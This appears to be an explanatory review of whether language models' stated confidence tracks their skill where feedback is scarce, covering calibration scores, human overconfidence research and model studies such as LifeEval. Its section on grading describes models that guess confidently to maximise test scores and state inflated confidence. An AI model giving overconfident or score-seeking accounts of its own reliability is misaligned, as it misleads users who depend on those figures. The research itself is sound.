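# Whether Language Models' Stated Confidence in Their Own Competence Tracks Their Skill Where Feedback Is Scarce

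## What is being asked, and how confidence is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be asked how sure they are of an answer. Researchers call the reply, whether a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", stated confidence or verbalized confidence. Where an answer key exists, anyone can check this confidence by counting how often answers given at 90% are correct. Finance, medicine and long-range forecasting often have no answer key, or have one only years later, which makes it much harder to tell whether a model's confidence reflects any ability.

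A model might give a 75% chance that a certain share will be higher in a year. Nobody can check the answer for twelve months, and even then a rise proves little. A coin toss would have predicted it correctly half the time, so one success raises the odds that the 75% was well founded, rather than a guess, by a factor of only 1.5 (0.75 divided by 0.5). An investor would like to know whether the model has skill, meaning performance above a simple baseline such as always giving the base rate. If six in ten shares rise in an ordinary year, a model that predicts a rise for every share will be right 60% of the time without knowing anything about any company.

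A low-feedback domain is a field where the outcomes that would show whether a judgement was right arrive late, depend heavily on chance, or are rare. When outcomes arrive late, the developer has often replaced the model before its forecasts can be checked. When they depend heavily on chance, sound judgements can fail and poor ones can succeed, as when a patient recovers despite the wrong treatment. When they are rare, there are too few cases to measure accuracy. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a banking crisis in a country at 2% and another puts it at 4%, it would take centuries of that country's history to tell which was closer.

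Feedback can also be permanently missing, because people see the outcome only for the action they took. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer learns how well candidates perform only by hiring them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school admissions and bail as other examples, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) adds medical diagnosis. A doctor who sends someone home without a biopsy may never learn what it would have found. Scoring a lending model only on approved applicants gives a skewed result, because the refused applicants who would have repaid never count against it.

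### Three questions a model may face

A user who asks a model "How sure are you?" may want to know the probability of an event, such as a share price rising; the probability that the model's answer is right, once it has said that the price will rise; or how good the model is at predicting share prices in general. For yes-or-no events, the first two give the same information, since a 20% chance of a rise means 80% confidence in the answer "no rise".

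A claim about competence covers answers the model has not yet given, and a sound estimate requires some knowledge of the model's own record, which is missing in a low-feedback domain. Such claims can still be checked for consistency without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives 75% confidence for each of a hundred share-price predictions, those figures imply that about 75 will be correct. If it also answers, when asked in general, that it cannot predict share prices, at least one of the two statements is wrong. A model can estimate its success before attempting a task (in-advance confidence) or after answering (after-the-fact confidence).

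A model can be well calibrated without having any skill. Suppose that half the shares on a list rise in a given year, and that a model gives each one a 50% chance of rising. Its forecasts match the frequency exactly but are useless for choosing shares. They also accurately reflect the model's inability to tell which shares will rise. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system which guesses at random between two options and reports 50% confidence each time gets a perfect score on the most common measure of calibration. A good score on that measure in share prediction therefore does not show competence, and low confidence there is not a defect. The 75% in the opening case is riskier, because only skill could justify it.

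Psychologists had to untangle the word "overconfidence" long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, split it in three:

- Overestimation: a student thinks she got five quiz questions out of ten right and got three.
- Overplacement: she thinks she came top of the class, and half the class did better.
- Overprecision: a hundred students are each 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

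Most tests of language models ask for confidence item by item, and Moore and Healy show that this format cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that a single answer is right is both at once. Studies of models generally report only average stated confidence minus average accuracy, and call a positive difference overconfidence. In psychology, the hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, and the Dunning-Kruger effect is the claim that the least skilled overestimate themselves most because they lack the skill to see their errors.

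### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be scored on calibration and discrimination, and a model may do well on one but not the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how much higher its confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition is the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance.

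Three scores recur in the research. One is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the fraction of answers that are correct, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Researchers use different numbers of bins, and some, including Tian and colleagues, square the gaps, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

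AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one, so it could be used as a reward in training.

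Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. The table shows the scores for five ways the model might have stated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
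| 100% on the 70 right answers, 99% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1 |

If 70% of answers are correct, a model that always states 90% confidence gets the same Brier score as one that always states 50%, because both are off by 20 points. A constant 70% would score 0.21, the lowest score any constant can get, and the squared 20-point error adds 0.04 to that. A constant 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The fourth model's stated confidence does help, and its Brier score is lower as a result.

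The last row, adapted from an example in Servajean and Servajean (2026), *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, has perfect discrimination but the worst Brier score of the five. Someone who knew the outcomes could correct it by reading "99%" as "wrong", whereas no relabelling could make the constant 70% distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Miscalibration is easy to fix for trivia questions, where outcomes are plentiful, but in a low-feedback domain there may not be enough known outcomes to fix it.

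Scores are also less reliable when few outcomes are known. If 40 perfectly calibrated forecasts with known results, all stated at about 70%, were sorted into ten bins of four, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.19. That is almost the same as the ECE from the real 20-point overconfidence in the table's first row. With 400 forecasts, it would drop to about 0.06.

Discrimination also has a drawback, because it depends on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, take the extreme case of someone who guesses on a two-choice task. Half the answers are right, but only by chance, so no degree of self-insight could identify them. An AUROC near 0.5 in share prediction may therefore reflect only a lack of skill at that task.

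Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′. It is based on d′, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, in standard deviations of the underlying signal. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the fraction of the available information that reached the ratings. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 means the judge lost 30% of the information.

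Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, on simple two-way choices such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The values ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely rose and fell with d′. In one comparison across tasks, AUROC ranked DeepSeek's model above Mistral's, but the ratio reversed that order.

The correction can be unreliable in fields where a model has little skill, because the ratio can take extreme values when d′ is close to zero, as Fleming and Lau warn. It also doesn't fit open-ended questions, which offer no pair of alternatives to choose between. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows that applying the formula to such data keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead measures the fraction of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal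 removes.

### The first studies, 2022 and 2023

The earliest work on these questions tested models that developers have long since replaced. Researchers at first measured a model's confidence mainly by its token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If a true statement can be phrased in twenty ways, the model may give each phrasing a low probability.

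"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems to write a confidence after each answer. The target was the model's own accuracy on that type of problem. This was the first demonstration of a model stating calibrated confidence in words. On new problems with several valid answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.341 for always stating the same confidence. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than that constant baseline, scoring 0.155 against 0.153.

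Lin and colleagues also distinguished calibration from honesty, which is saying what one's internal state supports. A model could become well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, and its stated confidence would then give no information about its own internal state. An honest model can also report an internal state that is inaccurate.

Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and measured confidence from internal probabilities, never from stated words. To measure a model's confidence in an answer it had already given, they showed it the answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability on "True", which they named P(True). Answers that the largest model rated above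 50% were right far more often than its answers in general.

They measured in-advance confidence with P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, then trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task it had not trained on, AUROC fell to 0.61. The Brier score rose to 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, because the model gave low values almost everywhere. When the training included that task, the figures improved to 0.85 and 0.11. This matters for low-feedback domains because the model learned to predict its own accuracy where answers were plentiful, and that ability carried over only partly to a new task.

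P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is for anyone rather than what the particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. P(IK) did reflect each model's own knowledge, but only slightly. Each model's average was about six percentage points higher on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other did (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, 0.48 against 0.41 for the other).

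In 2023, researchers turned to chatbots, which developers train further on human ratings of their replies. Tian and colleagues found that this training tends to make token probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence, and that asking the model for a number often works better. They compared stated confidence with output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers are when it gets the same question ten times. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.02, against 0.08 for consistency. On questions built around common misconceptions, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, so stated confidence was still the better measure, but its calibration was very poor.

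*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less favorable results. Across five models, including GPT-4, stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was often much lower. Methods with access to a model's internals separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the advantage Tian and colleagues report for asking a model its confidence is mainly in calibration, while the advantage of using its internals is in discrimination.

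All four studies used questions with an answer key. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed the field and found that results on calibration were still mixed and varied with the task. Overconfidence appeared in smaller models on all kinds of tasks, and in larger models mainly on hard ones.

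## What theory predicts when feedback is late or noisy

A stated confidence of 80% means that about 80% of judgements made with that confidence should be right. Reasoning about a single case cannot show whether they are. Forecasters learn this by making many judgements they feel equally sure of and finding out how many were right. Someone who never sees outcomes cannot tell whether they are right 95% or 60% of the time when they feel nearly certain.

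Feeling confident is a poor guide alone. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) notes that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality. Five newspaper articles that all repeat one analyst's prediction that a share will rise can feel like five separate reasons to expect it.

However, people can also learn how confident to be from other people's outcomes. Someone who has read that professional stock-pickers rarely beat the market can state low confidence in their own picks before making any. Kahneman and Klein recommend evaluating judgements in roughly this way, by asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the judge has had to learn its regularities. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which fields are predictable, but experiments are needed to show whether they apply this information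 to their own answers.

### How confidence survives without skill

By the 1970s, psychologists had documented many failures of expert judgement, yet the experts remained confident. Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain this in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). They start from the selective labels problem, which is that people see only the results of the actions they chose.

Suppose a company hires at random from a pool in which 60% of applicants would do well, and never learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it trains its hires and this raises their success rate to 80%, its managers' experience will suggest that they can pick good candidates, even though they chose at random.

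Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe the formal model behind the explanation, which combines the validity of the judgement, the base rate of success, the share of cases selected and the effect of the action itself. Under a wide range of conditions, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and remain overconfident. This is made worse because people tend to remember how often something happened but not how often it didn't, and they seldom look for evidence against their own views.

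Testing one's own judgement can also be expensive. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can spot generous tippers and gives them better service. The better service itself brings in good tips, which seem to prove him right. To test himself, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well, and he would lose money if his judgement was sound.

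Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) generalised the point by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. A learning environment is "kind" if the two match closely and "wicked" if they do not. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, involves an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

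By this definition, a language model trained on trivia questions is in a kind environment when it answers more of them, and in a wicked one when a user asks it about share prices, however good its training was. People are bad at noticing the difference. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) found in four experiments that people were insensitive to whether feedback on outcomes was useful.

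Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in expert judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses with excellent intuitions, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning that the cues a person can observe are stably related to what happens next. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with fast, clear feedback.

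They judged medicine and firefighting to have fairly high validity, and put the validity of predicting individual share prices or distant political events close to zero. They argued that if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. For political events, they relied on a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

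A language model may still have some skill in those fields. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can sometimes exploit regularities too weak for people to use, because they apply them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical methods beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and lost in 8. So a model that reports no ability at share prediction could also be wrong, though a claim of great ability would need much more evidence.

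A profession can also meet the conditions for some tasks but not others. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially without being good at judging whether its shares are underpriced. They get plenty of feedback on short-term questions, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous. Kahneman sees this as one source of overconfidence, because success at one task makes people feel competent at another that uses the same knowledge.

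### Weather forecasters and physicians

Evidence from people fits the theory fairly well. U.S. weather forecasters have given numerical probabilities of rain since the 1960s, and they learn the result within a day or so. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found these forecasts almost perfectly calibrated, so that when forecasters said 30%, it rained about 30% of the time. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence.

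Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied doctors who estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. At most about one in five of the patients given a probability of nearly 90% had pneumonia. The error is usually smaller for ordinary people. Lee Ross and colleagues collected more than 10,000 of people's predictions about their own and others' behaviour, and found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15%.

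The two professions differ in more than feedback. A doctor who misses a case of pneumonia may lose a patient, so doctors may give high estimates partly out of caution. Pneumonia was also uncommon among these patients, which left far more room to overestimate its probability than to underestimate it. The comparison is therefore consistent with the theory but cannot establish it.

Good calibration in one task does not guarantee good calibration in another, even for people with excellent feedback. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters do better at forecasting routine temperature and rain than hail. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) report that training people to be better calibrated had only limited effects on other tasks. However, Klein observed that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give judgements outside their specialty. Clear feedback may teach people the limits of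 their competence as well as how good they are within those limits.

### Where a language model could learn about its own skill

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of human text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours a certain kind of calibration. Training penalises the model more heavily the less probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model put too much total probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training should remove most of that error. This is consistent with OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this first stage and less well calibrated after later training.

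However, this stage calibrates the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, which is different from the confidence it states. A calibrated model whose training data doesn't include someone's birthday should spread its probability over all the days of the year, but its answer will still give one date, with no hint that it is a guess. If the model does state a confidence, it may be imitating how sure people sound on the subject. It may also learn from studies of human prediction that share prices are hard to forecast, but those studies contain no record of its own forecasts.

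When people rate a model's answers in later training, they can tell whether an answer about a stock sounds expert, but not whether the price will rise next year. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Developers also reward models for solving tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. Only this second kind of training depends on the model's own successes and failures. It usually rewards the right answer and ignores the stated confidence, so it may improve the model's skill without teaching it how skilled it is.

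How much of this is available differs between the three fields:

- Markets have the most data. Decades of prices provide an answer key for millions of short-term forecasts. But each outcome is mostly noise, and patterns can disappear once traders exploit them. A model may also remember what happened to a share, in which case a test on old prices measures its memory.
- Medicine has plenty of exam questions with known answers, but far fewer usable outcomes for prognosis. Hospital records are private, and five-year survival takes five years to observe. Treatment also changes the result: if doctors respond to a gloomy prediction with intensive care and the patient survives, the prediction looks wrong even if it was sound. A model could therefore get good feedback on medical knowledge and almost none on predicting what will happen to a patient, much like the financial analysts above.
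- Distant events have no answer key at all until they happen. Developers can use old long-range questions instead, but there are few of them, and a model trained on recent text already knows how they turned out.

A deployed model usually receives no information about what happened after it gave advice. A developer could collect the outcomes and train the model on them, or a user could supply them within a conversation, but neither happens by default.

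### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a question where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores better on average whenever that chance is above zero, so a developer who picks models by their test scores will favour those that always answer.

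They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors accordingly. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is exactly 75% sure, its expected score from answering is zero.

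The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion about real models needs further premises. One is that the influential tests do grade this way. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing an error.

Another premise is that test scores drive development strongly enough to shape this behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it, and one of their examples suggests that the pressure has limits. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors,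 and OpenAI released it even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

The argument also assumes that a model has a usable estimate of whether it is right. The 2026 paper provides some evidence from four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

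It helped to have each model answer twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, with no scoring rule stated, this cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The model's answers evidently contained information about their reliability that it had not used when deciding whether to answer. Answering twice may help less with forecasts, since a model can predict twice, for the same bad reason, that a share will rise.

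These results don't settle whether grading caused the overconfidence. Models might keep guessing after reading new rules because they learned to guess under the old ones, or because they misjudged their chances of being right. Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models under different grading rules to separate the two explanations.

The argument explains less about stated confidence than it may appear to. Right-or-wrong grading gives "Canberra, 55% sure" and "Canberra, 95% sure" the same score, so it rewards giving an answer but not attaching a high number to it. This explains why bad numbers go uncorrected, but a systematic tendency towards high numbers needs another cause, such as imitation or human ratings. Forecasting tests that use the Brier score do reward accurate confidence, because it is a proper scoring rule.

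### How many outcomes a test needs

Even with perfect record-keeping, noise limits how quickly anyone can learn whether a forecaster is skilled. Suppose a model predicts whether a share will rise or fall and is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Over *n* independent forecasts, its observed hit rate will typically differ from 55% by about 0.5/√*n*, the standard error. After 100 forecasts, that is 5 percentage points, as large as the model's advantage over the coin toss.

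It takes about 780 forecasts to bring the standard error down to 1.8 points, which gives a two-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of detecting the model's advantage. At one forecast a week, collecting them would take 15 years.

Badly inflated confidence takes far fewer outcomes to expose than slightly inflated confidence. Suppose the same model says "75%" each time when its true hit rate is 55%, and an analyst uses the Brier score to compare that report with a report of "55%". The 75% report scores worse whenever the observed hit rate is below 65%, the midpoint. The analyst therefore has to distinguish a hit rate of 55% from one of 65%, and after about 100 outcomes that 10-point gap equals two standard errors. If the model says "60%" instead, the midpoint is 57.5% and the gap is only 2.5 points. A gap one quarter the size requires sixteen times as many outcomes, or about 1,600.

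The table puts these tests on the same footing. In every row, the model's true hit rate is 55%.

| What the record has to show | Outcomes for two standard errors | Outcomes for 80% power | Years for 80% power, at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" scores worse than "55%" | 32 | 63 | 1.2 |
| "75%" scores worse than "55%" | 100 | 190 | 3.7 |
| The hit rate is above 50% | 400 | 780 | 15 |
| "60%" scores worse than "55%" | 1,600 | 3,100 | 60 |

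An analyst can therefore detect gross overconfidence well before a lack of skill or a slight exaggeration. Rejecting the stated 75% at two standard errors, without comparing it with another report, takes only about 25 outcomes. After a year of weekly forecasts, an investor could often tell that a model's 75% was too high but would still have little idea whether the model was any better than a coin flip.

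Luck is more misleading when there are many forecasters to choose from. If a hundred models with no skill each made a hundred two-way forecasts, about three of them would be right at least 60 times. A developer who picked the model with the best record would probably pick one of these. Kahneman and Klein write that people who succeed by chance acquire an illusion of skill, and that finance has many examples.

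All these numbers assume independent outcomes, which low-feedback domains seldom provide. A model that predicts a rise for 20 shares in the same week will get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether the market rises. If the correlation between any two of its results is 0.3, the variance of its hit rate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be if they were independent. The 20 forecasts then contain about as much information as three independent ones. Showing a 55% hit rate would take about 5,200 forecasts over five years instead of 780 over nine months. Predicting which shares will beat the market reduces the problem, because market-wide movements then largely cancel out.

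Overlapping forecast periods also reduce the evidence each outcome adds. If a model forecasts a share's price one year ahead every week, each forecast shares 51 of its 52 weeks with the next. A year of these forecasts provides little more evidence than a single one. In long-range forecasting, one war or recession can determine the answers to dozens of questions.

### Three rival predictions

Theory suggests three ways a language model might behave when it moves from a well-tested domain to one where feedback is scarce, but does not determine which to expect. Each would produce a different pattern in the data.

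Confidence may carry over unchanged from one subject to another. A model that is usually 85% sure of its trivia answers, and usually right, would then be 85% sure about share prices too. Research on people gives this some support. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that people ignore how reliable the evidence is when they predict intuitively. Kahneman had seen the same thing as a psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt as sure as before about each new candidate. If models behave like this, their overconfidence will grow by as much as their accuracy falls.

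Confidence might instead fall to match skill. A model could learn from its training text that nobody predicts share prices well, and apply this to itself as Klein's engineers do. Its average confidence would then be close to its hit rate, even if it could not tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. Confidence might also fall only partway. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, told people that a judgement task was virtually impossible, and their confidence dropped only modestly.

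Low stated confidence alone would not show that a model's confidence tracks its skill, because the model might report low confidence on anything that looks like a forecast. Researchers can check this by including easy predictions, such as whether a broad share index will move by less than 20% in the next week. A model whose confidence tracks its skill should report high confidence on these and low confidence on whether a single share will rise or fall.

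The remaining possibility is that a model's stated confidence carries no information about its accuracy in any domain. The model might, for example, say "85%" to most questions out of habit. On share prices alone, this would look the same as confidence carried over unchanged from questions with an answer key. Testing the model on those questions would reveal the difference, because a model with some self-knowledge would have an AUROC above 0.5. A useful test therefore needs the same model, asked in the same way, in both kinds of domain.

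## Tests of whether overconfidence is greatest where skill is lowest

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy by asking it progressively harder questions with known answers, so they don't have to wait for outcomes such as share prices. They can also give the same questions to weak and strong models to test whether the weakest overestimate their skill the most.

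### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, with an analysis plan registered in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Pooling the paper's results for each model and question set gives lower averages, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points.

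That gap combines errors in opposite directions. The table averages the 11 models' results on each set, with overconfidence calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
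| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. This is the hard-easy effect, which psychologists documented in people in the 1970s.

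Overconfidence will be greatest where skill is lowest if confidence changes less than accuracy does, even if the model has no special weakness for hard questions. Suppose a model's confidence matches its accuracy at 75% and moves half as far as accuracy does from there. It will state 85% confidence on questions it gets right 95% of the time, and 55% on questions it gets right 35% of the time.

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, however. The trivia questions have two possible answers and the logic puzzles have five. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer from the dataset, which the prompt presents as the model's own, instead of answering a question itself. A cleaner test would vary only the difficulty.

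### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval for this purpose. They tell the model a person's sex and current age and ask how old the person will be at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within a set number of years (1, 5, 10 or 20) of the truth. A smaller number makes the question harder.

The researchers score each guess against actuarial tables from the US Social Security Administration, rather than against anyone's actual death. If the model guesses age *g* and the radius is *r* years, the true probability of success is

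*p* = Σ *S*(*i*) × *q*(*i*), summed over every age *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*.

Here *S*(*i*) is the chance that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*(*i*) is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. For a guess of 78 with a radius of 5 years, the sum covers ages 73 to 83.

Nobody can know when a stranger will die, so even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. The models' guesses had a true probability of about 53%, close to that limit. LifeEval resembles forecasting more than a trivia quiz does, because chance limits how often any forecaster can be right and the model has to recognise that limit. Forecasts are slow to score because outcomes are scarce, but LifeEval avoids this problem because the tables give the true probability, so a single answer shows how overconfident the model was.

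At a radius of 1 year, where the questions were hardest, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, where the questions were easiest, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two, a little over half the 82-point rise in the true probability.

The average combines very different results from two kinds of model. Michael and colleagues classed five of the 11 models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six as chat models.

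| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two groups were almost equally good at guessing ages, so skill cannot explain the difference in their confidence. The last row measures the hard-easy effect directly. A value of 0 means that confidence fell point for point as the questions got harder, and 1 means that it didn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the radius. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.05.

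Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in size, age and training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, scored 0.19, about the same as the reasoning models. The reasoning models also did not have an advantage on every task. On HaluEval, where 52% of the answers were true, the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, the highest of all 11 models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident.

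The actuarial tables are public, so some models had probably seen them in training. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in every response and look for signs that the model had used specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses, with higher rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (71%) and OpenAI's o3 (50%). The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no such evidence, but this left at most 45 responses from each of those three models, too few to say much about them.

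The two Claude Sonnet models are more informative, because only three of their 1,502 responses showed strong evidence of table use. Their calibration errors were 0.040 and 0.063, lower than any chat model's. The advantage of reasoning models therefore doesn't depend entirely on remembered tables, unless the Claude models used them without this showing in their responses. A model that remembers the tables can use them to work out how confident to be. No such tables exist for share prices, so the good results on LifeEval may not carry over to them.

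Newer models still show the effect when their skill drops because a question isn't in English. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average outside English, and by more than 7 points in Swahili and Tamil. In most cases, confidence fell by less than accuracy. The gap was largest for safety questions in Swahili and knowledge questions in Tamil. On reasoning questions, confidence and accuracy fell by about the same amount.

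### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

On the logic puzzles in Michael and colleagues' study, four of the 11 models got about 96% right and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven got 37% right and stated 78% confidence. Their accuracy was 59 points lower, but their confidence was only 16 points lower.

Researchers who find this pattern in language models often call it a Dunning-Kruger effect. The name comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), in which the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to estimate how well they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Students in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low.

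Kruger and Dunning also proposed that the cause is a lack of knowledge needed both to do a task and to judge the result. Writing a grammatical sentence takes much the same knowledge as noticing an ungrammatical one, so people who lack it make more mistakes and also fail to see them. Even if the students in the bottom quarter did overestimate themselves, this explanation could be wrong.

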